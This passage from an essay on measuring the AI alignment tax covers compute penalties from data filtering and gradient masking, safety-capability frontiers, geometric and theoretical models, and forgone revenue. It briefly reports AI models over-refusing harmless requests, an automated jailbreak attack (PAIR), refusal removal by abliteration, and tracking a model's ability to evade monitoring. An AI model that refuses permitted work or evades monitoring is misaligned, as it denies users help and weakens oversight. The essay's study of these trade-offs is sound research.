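|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |

Gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5%, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. The filters appear to have a negative tax on general knowledge because they replaced the articles they removed with more general text. With a fixed budget, a model that skips biology sees more history and geography than the baseline. A company that cared only about history and geography could have made the same change without considering safety. If a company had no more general text to add, filtering would shorten its training run instead of improving its model.

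The weak filter made the model worse at medicine and chemistry because it removed biology articles, which also teach some of both. The strict filter did far more damage because it removed the articles on those subjects as well. Gradient masking did more damage than the weak filter but less than the strict one. It kept the medicine and chemistry articles, but some of what the model learned from them probably went into the part of the network that the researchers later deleted.

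The sign of the tax depends on what the developer values. On general knowledge, filtering has a negative tax and gradient masking has a small positive one. For a medical company, the weak filter has a small tax, while the strict filter and gradient masking have very large ones.

Shilov and colleagues treat this small experiment as a proof of concept. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, and biology is probably a larger share of Wikipedia than dangerous text is of a real training set. The 99% penalty for biology is also an extrapolation, because it corresponds to about 1% of the largest model's compute, and the smallest model on the curve used about 2%.

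Gradient masking can also produce two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and a safe one for everyone else. This doesn't work well with the settings in the table, because the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before the deletion. With looser masking, the full version's penalty fell to 30% for biology and 3% for adjacent fields, and general knowledge improved by 1%. After the deletion, the penalty on biology was 88%, so the safe version had lost somewhat less biology knowledge than with the table's settings.

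### An intended slowdown is not a tax

The compute penalties for biology measure an intended effect, so they count as a benefit. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a much larger penalty of this kind. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep them ignorant of medicine, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier to find individual tokens related to medicine, then hid those tokens from the model or left them out of its training, rather than removing whole documents.

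For the largest models, hiding medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, meaning that an unfiltered model could have reached the same medical loss with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when training text grows in proportion to the model, the range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters covers a factor of about 900 in compute. So the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the baseline curve below its smallest model, and only its rough size is reliable.

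The tax is the performance lost on subjects the developer meant to keep, and here it was small. The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions about science and other subjects, except that filtering tokens slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine, the filtered subject. On two medical exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

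Slowdowns and penalties express the same comparison, so the two studies can share a scale. The Wikipedia filters' penalties of 95% and 96% are slowdowns of about 20 and 25 times. These are close to the 30 times that Rathi and Radford found for removing documents, although the subjects and training text were different. Slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 times are penalties of 97% and 99.99%, which look almost equal, so multiples better describe how thoroughly a method removed something.

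Whether a slowdown counts as a benefit or a tax depends on the developer's intentions. The strict filter's 67% penalty on medicine and chemistry is a heavy tax if the developer wanted a model that knows those subjects, but a partial success if the developer wanted to remove them too. Researchers therefore have to name the subjects the developer meant to keep before they report any average, because an average over all subjects would mix the tax with the benefits.

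Researchers can also express a safety gain as the effort needed to undo it. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on an equal mix of biology and other text until the models had relearned biology. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles knowledge after training, needed 13 million tokens of biology text. The gradient-masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million.

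By this measure, the weak filter gave nearly the same protection as gradient masking with a much smaller compute penalty. The case for gradient masking is strongest when the labels miss much of the dangerous text. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled, the masked model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, whereas a filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

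### Safety spending and delay

All the figures so far come from comparing two models. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) instead measures the tax as total spending on safety divided by total spending on capability, in dollars or researcher-months. If a technology needs a 10% safety tax, a developer has to spend at least a tenth as much on safety as on capability to avert the risk.

The required percentage can change as the technology becomes more powerful. Some safety problems have a lasting solution, as when error-correcting codes solved noisy signals with a small continuing overhead. Others, like computer security, need continuous spending because new technology brings new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt expects the typical tax to start low, since a weak technology does little harm, and to peak while the safety research is incomplete. It would then settle at a steady level once people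 know how to make the technology safe.

The height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax. A peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to manage, but one at which safety cost 1,000 times as much as capability would need very serious coordination. A sudden or long peak is also harder to handle. Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

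This measure improves on score losses by tying the cost to a level of safety. Cotton-Barratt allows for several curves, one for each level of risk that society might accept, and a lower risk needs more spending. However, nobody knows in advance how much spending is enough. Deciding what counts as safety work is also a problem. For InstructGPT, the estimate that included staff and software was several times the estimate for computation alone.

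The loss curve links this measure to the others. If a company with a fixed budget spends 10% as much on safety as on capability, its capability spending falls by about 9%. If training compute falls by the same proportion, the loss rises by about 0.5% with β at 0.05, or 1% with β at 0.1. This leaves out any capability that the safety work adds, which can be large for human-feedback training.

Delay can be converted as well. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in software, since, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the effective compute behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year, a company that releases a model d months late is competing with models that have had more of it:

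tax from delay = g^(d/12) − 1

The table shows the result for two illustrative growth rates. The delays are the nine months OpenAI took to align GPT-3 and the three months Leike later thought possible.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Three months' delay | Nine months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41% | 183% |
| 10 times | 78% | 462% |

The choice of g can therefore more than double the tax, and an old estimate of g may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated, but by only 40%, starting in October 2024. These rates measure progress in ability, so converting them into a value for g also requires estimating how much effective compute each gain represents.

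The formula also assumes that safety work delays release by its full duration. But a company can start training its next model while it is still aligning the current one, and it can do some safety work during pretraining. The relevant delay is how far safety work pushes back the release date, which may be much less than the time the safety team spends.

### Where the conversion fails

No amount of compute can repair some losses, such as the one in the last row of the first table. If a model reliably refuses a harmless request, best-of-4 will usually produce four refusals. If a classifier blocks the request, as Anthropic's classifiers did with the programs Fable 5 was supposed to rebuild in ProgramBench, giving the model more compute doesn't help. The unsafe model can also have shortcomings that compute can't repair. Leike thinks most OpenAI customers would probably prefer InstructGPT to a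 base model of similar size even if OpenAI used a lot of inference compute on the base model.

Such cases don't show up in the training formula because it gives a finite answer for any loss. The strict filter removed the articles on medicine and chemistry, and training on more history would teach the model very little chemistry. Yet the filter's 67% penalty implies that three times as much compute would repair the damage in both subjects.

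Training compute and inference compute aren't interchangeable. A company trains a model once but runs inference for every answer. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute and answering requests over its lifetime takes 400. A 6% tax on training adds 6 units, and a 6% tax on inference adds 24. For a research model with few users, the training tax could easily be larger.

Making up a loss with more training can also increase the compute needed for inference. If the company uses 6% more training compute in the usual way, by training a slightly larger model on proportionally more text, the model will have about 3% more parameters. Each answer then takes about 3% more compute, which adds 12 units over the model's lifetime, on top of the 6 extra units for training. A study that reports only the extra training compute would miss two thirds of the total increase.

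Loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Two companies publicly disagreed about this in late 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare models from different companies. Companies could agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures used to set such limits. The post also quotes a METR staff member who considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

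Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, each of which also affects its use for measuring the alignment tax.

The most serious problem is that the pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 has a combined capability score of 142.5 and GPT-4o has 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. Models also learn to be helpful and harmless after pretraining, so a tax calculated from the loss would leave out refusal training.

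This objection is weaker against the Wikipedia experiment, which compared models of the same design that had no reinforcement learning. There, the loss is a fair measure of how much pretraining the safety method wasted. It doesn't measure how much of a 5% penalty would remain after the later stages of training, which could make up the difference or widen it. The medical experiment shows that a drawback can appear only in those later stages. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, while the models trained on token-filtered data did not.

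Another of Kaplan's objections is that a developer can make the loss worse without making the model weaker, and so avoid a limit with almost no downside. This would make the measured alignment tax too high. Shilov and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem. Deleting part of a network can make it assign absurdly low probabilities to certain words, which raises the loss far more than the missing knowledge alone would. In the Wikipedia experiment, they fitted a simple correction to each model's predictions before calculating the losses.

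Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. An alignment tax based on the loss could create a similar incentive, because a company could report a low tax by doing its safety work after pretraining, when the measure wouldn't count it.

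In addition to the loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Overall capability would also be a better basis for the alignment tax than the loss, because researchers could fit the compute curve to it directly. But they would have to train models of several sizes through every stage, with and without the safety measure, which few organisations besides the largest companies can afford. The capability score would also come from benchmarks, so saturation and chance variation would affect the compute figure.

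## Tracing the trade-off between safety and capability

A researcher can't tell from a loss in points or compute alone whether another method would have made the model equally safe with a smaller loss. To find out, they can plot each available model on a graph by its safety and capability. A model is dominated if another is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The models that aren't dominated form the safety-capability frontier.

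A baseline and a safe model supply only two points on this graph. Suppose that safety training takes a model from 80 to 90 on a safety test and from 72 to 70 on a capability test. Dividing the capability lost by the safety gained gives a tax rate of 0.2 capability points per safety point, which would predict a capability of 68 at perfect safety. But the curve may not be straight between or beyond those two points, and the last few points of safety may reduce capability far more than the first. Two points are also not enough to judge the method. If another method reaches a safety score of 90 with a capability of 72, the loss came from the choice of method, because that level of safety didn't require any loss of capability.

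A developer moves along a frontier by adjusting a setting that a method already has, such as how heavily training weights refusals. More of one quality then means less of the other. A shift of the frontier happens when a new method produces combinations that no earlier method could. Comparing models at equal safety separates the two:

tax at safety level s = capability of the baseline − highest capability of any available model with safety of at least s

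Any further loss is the method's shortfall from the frontier, which a developer could avoid by switching methods.

### Four versions of one model

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *SafeRI*. They worked with models that take both images and text, mainly Qwen3.5-9B, which had already been through safety training. They aimed to remove the remaining safety failures without making the model worse at other tasks.

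Ma and colleagues use an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. They trained it on answers that begin to go wrong, change course with a phrase such as "I should stop here", and continue safely. An adapter that is always on changes every answer, including those that were already fine, so they added a detector that reads the model's internal state at each token and estimates the risk that the answer is about to become unsafe. When the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter switches on for the next eight tokens, and the count restarts each time the estimate exceeds 0.8 again. Otherwise, the original model writes the answer.

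The SafeRI system was compared with its own adapter left permanently on and with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The safety score averages five tests, and the general score averages three tests of image understanding.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General | Safety gained | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.56 | 67.85 | – | – |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | 2.32 | 0.21 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 60.44 | 2.85 | 7.41 |
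| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 | 2.29 | 22.90 |

SafeRI and DPO differ by 0.03 points on safety and almost 23 points on general ability. A study that compared only the DPO model with the starting model would have reported a loss of ten capability points for each point of safety gained. SafeRI reached nearly the same safety while losing 0.21 capability points, so about 22.7 of the 22.9 points DPO lost are its distance from the frontier, the best capability achievable at a given level of safety.

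The frontier here consists of the starting model, SafeRI and the always-on adapter. Moving from the starting model to SafeRI reduces capability by 0.09 points for each point of safety gained, and moving from SafeRI to the always-on adapter reduces it by almost 14. The tax rate therefore depends on which part of the frontier the developer wants to be on.

The same four versions of Llama3.2-Vision-11B form a smoother curve. From the starting model to SafeRI, the always-on adapter and then DPO, each version is safer and less capable than the one before, so all four are on the frontier. For each extra point of safety, capability falls by 0.7 points on the first step, 3.0 on the second and 8.2 on the last.

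Models rarely match on safety as closely as SafeRI and DPO did, so comparing them at equal safety usually requires estimating scores between the measured ones. Drawing a straight line between two models' scores is reasonable because a developer can reach any point on it, on average, by sending some requests to one model and the rest to the other. For example, Ma and colleagues also tested a method called SafeProbing on Qwen3.5-9B, and the resulting model scored 88.07 on safety and 57.23 on general ability. Sending 65% of requests to SafeRI and 35% to the starting model would give the same safety score and a general score of 67.7, about 10.5 points higher than SafeProbing's. The mixture matches SafeProbing's safety only on average, however, and an attacker who can repeat a request will eventually reach the less safe model.

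### What the two axes leave out

Part of SafeRI's advantage comes from what Ma and colleagues counted as safety. Three of their five tests measure whether the model avoids harmful answers. A fourth, XSTest, also penalizes over-refusal, which is a loss of usefulness and so arguably belongs on the capability axis. The always-on adapter scored 81.3 on XSTest, while the starting model and SafeRI both scored 90.5.

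On the three harm tests alone, SafeRI failed about 1.0% of the time, DPO 0.16% and the always-on adapter 0.13%, so SafeRI no longer dominates DPO. The closest match for DPO is the always-on adapter, which is about as safe and 15.5 points better on general ability. DPO is still a poor choice, but its shortfall in general ability is a third smaller than it was against SafeRI, and the alignment tax at that level of safety is 7.4 points instead of 0.2.

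The small differences are uncertain. Over three training runs, SafeRI's general score varied by about 0.6 points, so its 0.21-point tax could be zero or slightly negative. Ma and colleagues also appear to have chosen their settings using the benchmarks they report, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is. With the adapter on for four tokens instead of eight, the general score was 65.0. With twelve, the safety score was 86.5, no better than the starting model's. Both alternatives were worse than eight tokens on one score and no better on the other, so varying the number of tokens did not trace a smooth trade-off.

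Comparing only safety and capability also leaves out response time. On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per answer and the starting model 7.5, although SafeRI's answers were shorter. A model can also average well on fixed tests without resisting a determined attacker. PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request, succeeded within ten attempts on 25.3% of harmful tasks against the starting model and on 24.1% against SafeRI.

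### A geometric model of the tax

Tracing a frontier by experiment requires training many models. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) instead tries to derive the frontier's shape from the internal representations of a single model. Young treats the list of numbers that represents text inside the model as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and moving it in another makes it more capable.

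Let v be the safety direction and c the capability direction, each of length 1, with an angle α between them. Safety training moves the representation by some amount δ. The resulting gains are the distances moved along each direction:

ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ

A positive ΔC means the model became more capable, and a negative ΔC means it became less capable, which is the alignment tax. Developers limit how far training can move the representation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Young represents this limit as a budget B, the maximum length of δ.

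The frontier is the largest ΔS for each value of ΔC. To find it, split the safety direction into a part along c and a part along u, a direction at right angles to c:

v = c cos α + u sin α

The change δ can be split the same way. It moves the representation by ΔC along c and by some distance y along u. Movement in any other direction uses up budget without affecting either score. The safety gain is then:

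ΔS = ΔC cos α + y sin α

The budget requires ΔC² + y² to be at most B², so the largest possible y is √(B² − ΔC²). Substituting it gives Young's frontier:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If the directions are at right angles, cos α is 0 and sin α is 1. A developer can then use the whole budget for safety and leave capability unchanged, which is roughly the goal of null-space training. At other angles, the curve is part of an ellipse.

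Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. With one capability, this is cos²α, where α is the angle between the two directions. The most safety available without changing capability is B√(1 − rate), where B is the budget, so at a low rate nearly all the budget can go to safety.

Unfortunately, squaring removes the sign. Using the whole budget along v gives the largest possible safety gain and changes capability by B cos α. The table shows the results for five angles.

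| Angle α | Tax rate (cos²α) | Capability change at the largest safety gain | Safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +B | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | B |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5B | 0.87B |
| 180° | 1 | −B | 0 |

The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but the safest model is more capable than the baseline at 60° (a negative tax) and less capable by the same amount at 120° (an ordinary tax). Because the rate is squared, it measures how strongly safety training will affect capability, but not whether the effect will be a loss or a gain. The signed quantity −cos α could distinguish the two.

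Young's March 2026 revision does not fix this. It includes a result on negative taxes, which shows that improving a capability can also improve safety when the two directions broadly agree. However, it keeps the squared rate and still says a rate of 1 means that "any safety gain requires capability loss". It also describes an angle near 0° as the hard case, where gaining safety reduces capability almost one for one. By Young's own formula, ΔS equals ΔC at 0°, so safety and capability rise together, and the one-for-one loss occurs at 180°. The description would be correct if v pointed towards danger instead of safety, which may be what Young means when discussing dangerous capabilities.

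A single rate loses even more information when there are several capabilities, because safety training could improve one and damage another. Young defines a separate rate for each capability, but squares these too.

### What the geometry assumes

The model depends on safety and capability being linear directions. As evidence, Young cites refusal, which researchers have controlled by editing a single direction, as in abliteration. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, provides evidence against it. If safety has no linear region of its own, a measured angle between "safety" and "capability" may not describe the effect of training.

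Young acknowledges other limits. The analysis holds only for small changes, because a large one could rotate the directions. It describes the average over many inputs, so it provides little information about attackers who search for the worst case. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a developer who picks a poor one could measure a low tax for something that isn't safety.

Young's theory also makes untested predictions about model size. Young divides the tax rate into a part that comes from the tasks themselves and a part that comes from squeezing many unrelated features into limited space. As an example of the first part, persuasive and manipulative writing may overlap because both require modelling what a reader believes, and a larger model would not remove that overlap. The second part should be about m/d, where m is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety and d is the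 number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities, it would be 0.01 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.005 in one with 8,000. It would not shrink if the number of capabilities grew in proportion to the dimensions.

Young proposes measuring the rate for each task across a family of models, to see which rates fall with size and which level off. This would be a much more precise test than the comparisons of small and large models described earlier, which measured lost points on a few benchmarks. Young says that existing results, including those from null-space training, fit the theory but aren't evidence for it, because many other theories of a gradual trade-off would also fit them.

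### How far training falls short of the limit

A curve drawn through existing models shows only what current methods achieve. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the best that any method could do. Their proxy for safety is reward, the score from a reward model, and their proxy for capability is KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the starting model's. This assumes that a model that has changed less has kept more of its abilities.

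For any strength λ of the penalty on change, the best possible model has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". High-reward answers become more likely and low-reward ones less likely, and a smaller λ strengthens this effect. Since the formula uses only the starting model and the reward, Monteiro Paes and colleagues could estimate the whole frontier by sampling answers from the starting model, without training anything. About a thousand samples per request were enough.

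They then compared real methods with this limit on a safety task, using a 7-billion-parameter model, and on a summarising task, using a smaller one. Best-of-n, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers, came close to the limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms, gained only a fraction of the reward available for the same amount of change, even though the team searched widely for good settings. So some of the tax measured after reinforcement learning may come from inefficient training, and better algorithms could remove that part. Using best-of-n instead would move the tax to inference compute.

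KL divergence is only a rough measure of lost capability, because learning to follow instructions changes a model's answers a great deal while making it more useful, and a small change to a few crucial words can ruin a proof. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in the reward model do more damage as the KL penalty weakens, so the part of the calculated frontier where the penalty is weakest may show high reward scores without much extra safety.

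### Agents on a single line

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained many versions of the same models to trace a trade-off between safety and helpfulness in agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a medical records system. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another model simulates the tools and a judge scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

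Few of these tasks call for refusal. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug Metformin but doesn't say by how much. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed a dose of 1,500 mg and entered it in the records, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

Plaut used DPO to train versions of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some versions trained on examples chosen for safety, some on examples chosen for helpfulness, some on one set and then the other, and some on examples that scored well on both. Plaut trained each version on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, using a different judge from the one that had scored its training examples.

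The changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to one downward-sloping line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals together only produced another point on that line. The order of training affected where a model ended up. Models trained for safety and then helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness, while models trained in the reverse order kept only about 4–11% of the helpfulness gain.

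These results show movement along a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, with no clear shift in the trade-off itself. Better combinations of the two are possible. One judge scored OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose answers were among the training examples, at 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while three of the four starting models scored between 2.17 and 2.32 for helpfulness and below 1.5 for safety. The scoring also allows an agent to earn full marks on both by using its tools to find out what is safe and then acting. Across the answers in the training data, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated.

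Plaut leaves open whether the line reflects a limit of DPO, too little data or a real conflict between the goals. The combined goal had far fewer suitable training examples than either goal alone, which might explain why training on it did no better. The experiment also covers only one training method and one benchmark. A developer could reasonably conclude that this method has a high alignment tax, but not that safe agents must be less helpful.

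### Averaging the weights

A developer who has a model's weights from before and after alignment can trace a curve with less compute by averaging the two sets in different proportions. This gives a series of models in between, with no further training. Lin and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating the alignment tax of RLHF* (2024) and found that it gave the best balance between reward and task performance of the methods they compared.

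Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, extended the idea to calibration, which they measured with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Instruction tuning made this error much larger in every model they tested. On GPQA, it raised the models' average confidence from about 40% to over 90%, without a matching gain in accuracy.

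The blended models recovered much of the lost calibration, and some were more accurate than either of the two models they combined. The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B at four proportions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, IFEval tests instruction-following, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic text.

| Share of aligned model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen safety |
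|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

With a share of 0.4, the blend scored about 2 points above the base model on MMLU-Pro and more than 4 above the aligned one, with less than half of the aligned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues describe the result as a superior frontier, which is accurate for accuracy and calibration. The gains were larger in bigger models, and a share of 0.5 worked well across several tests, so the gains don't depend on tuning the share for each test.

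The last two columns, however, show that the blend that did best on knowledge lost almost half of the aligned model's score on following instructions and essentially all of its ToxiGen gain. Even a blend with only a tenth of the base model lost 28 of the 43 points that alignment had added on ToxiGen. The 0.4 blend improves on the base model on a graph of knowledge against safety, but it is no substitute for the aligned model, and a graph of only two measures can hide losses on others.

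Hu and colleagues warn developers to test blended models for safety. They also argue that a blend is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their own results don't quite support this. The Qwen2.5-7B blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3, though the difference is small and may be chance.

### Whether the safety score measures safety

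A change in capability alone can alter the safety score on which every point on these graphs depends. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Some of the training used multiple-choice science questions from a test called ARC, where the right answer is a single letter. The models overlearned this format and began answering the harmful questions with a letter or a word.

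Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, marked many useless answers as unsafe, such as "C" in reply to a request for dangerous instructions. After the science training, the measured rate of harmful answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard had misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

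This can make a safety method appear to greatly improve safety with little loss of capability. SafeLoRA adjusts a model's new training to preserve its earlier safety behaviour. With SafeLoRA, the same Qwen model had a harm rate of 5.8%, an apparent safety gain of 43 points, and lost only about one point of accuracy on the science questions. But SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so part of the gain probably came from the judge having real sentences to read. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence beside every safety score. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), a study of editing models' internal features, uses a similar check, counting an unsafe answer as a successful attack only if it also passes tests for repetition, length and variety of words.

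The error can also run the other way, making a weak model look safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines agents that operate a phone. An agent that fails to do anything useful at the critical moment causes no harm, so a test that only counts harmful actions would score it as safe. When the experimenters degraded what the agents could see, apparent harmlessness rose because the agents failed to act. The ability to avoid such failures had a correlation of 0.91 with general skill at using a phone. If safety training damages an agent badly enough, the damage can therefore appear on the graph as extra safety, making the trade-off look better than it is.

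*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, avoids giving agents credit for incompetence by pairing each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin. In one pair, an agent has to merge a code change. A failing check blocks the merge in the risky version, and the check passes in the twin. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts. Different agents may therefore have scores based on different tasks, so a researcher measuring the tax should compare the safe model and the baseline only on tasks that both can do.

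Excessive caution can also inflate a score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on F1, the benchmark's main measure, which combines the share of unsafe records a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Five of the 21 models in the audit score lower than this program. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

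Even when a model's answers are coherent, whether it appears to have become safer can depend on the test. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, it gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more often on BeaverTails-Intent. It would therefore be on opposite sides of its baseline on the two graphs.

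## Counting revenue forgone

Two models on the same safety-capability frontier can earn very different amounts, because customers pay for some abilities and ignore others. A developer can therefore also express the alignment tax as the revenue it gives up by selling the safe model, less the losses that the safety measure avoids:

tax = PV(unsafe model's revenue) − PV(safe model's revenue) − PV(losses avoided)

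PV stands for present value, what a future sum is worth today. At a yearly discount rate r, the present value of a payment in t years is the payment divided by (1 + r)^t. The losses avoided are the expected costs of incidents, fines and forced withdrawals from the market that the safety measure makes less likely. If the safety measure also makes each answer more expensive to produce, the company has to add that cost, because it lowers profit without lowering revenue.

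Suppose an unsafe model would earn $100 million a year for two years and the safe one earns $95 million. At a discount rate of 10%, the lost revenue has a present value of $8.7 million. The safety measure also prevents incidents that would each cost the company $200 million. If the unsafe model had a 2% chance of such an incident each year, the measure would save $4 million a year on average, and the present value of the tax over the two years would be $1.7 million. If the chance were 3%, the tax would be −$1.7 million. The sign of the tax depends on the probability of an incident that has not happened, which is much harder to estimate than sales.

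The formula also counts only the losses that the company itself would bear. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth. If a safety measure removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of that attack, it would save the public $5 billion on average but save Anthropic at most $0.8 billion. If the measure reduced revenue by $2 billion, it would be worthwhile for society but still impose a tax of at least $1.2 billion on the company.

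Developers care more about this figure than about test points because they have investments to repay. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years (Mills, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026). The leading laboratories have to make a profit on that spending while keeping customers from moving to cheaper open models. Some companies also have aims besides revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against responsible AI development.

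Outsiders can seldom observe forgone revenue. Nobody sold the unsafe model, so it has no sales figures, and companies usually report the safe model's sales only as part of a total. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A safety measure that lowered sales by 1% would have cost $170 million that quarter, but nobody could find that loss in the total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the total had grown by about 45% in three months.

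### One quality loss at several prices

The same technical loss can cost one company a fifth of its revenue and another almost nothing. A simple model of customer choice illustrates this. Two companies sell similar models at the same price, and a customer's odds of choosing the first company depend on the difference in quality:

odds of choosing the first company = e^(its quality − the rival's quality)

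If the two models are equally good, the odds are 1 and each company has half the market. A safety measure that lowers the quality of the first company's model by 0.4 multiplies its odds by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67, so customers would then choose the rival's model about 60% of the time. The table shows the effect on companies with different starting shares.

| Share before the safety measure | Share after | Revenue lost |
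|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 50% | 40.1% | 20% |
| 90% | 85.8% | 4.7% |

Most customers of a company with 90% of the market prefer it by a wide margin, so few of them switch over a safety measure. A small company is likely to lose a larger share of its customers. A rival's new model can therefore change the measured tax, even if the safe model and the safety measure stay the same.

The revenue a company loses depends just as much on its rival's safety work. If both companies adopt the measure and both lose 0.4, their shares don't change and neither loses revenue. Leike makes a version of this argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, writing that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant taxes unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them. But if customers can also choose to buy nothing, both companies still lose some revenue. If a third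 of customers initially choose each company and a third choose neither, a company loses 25% of its revenue when it adopts the measure alone and 14% when both adopt it.

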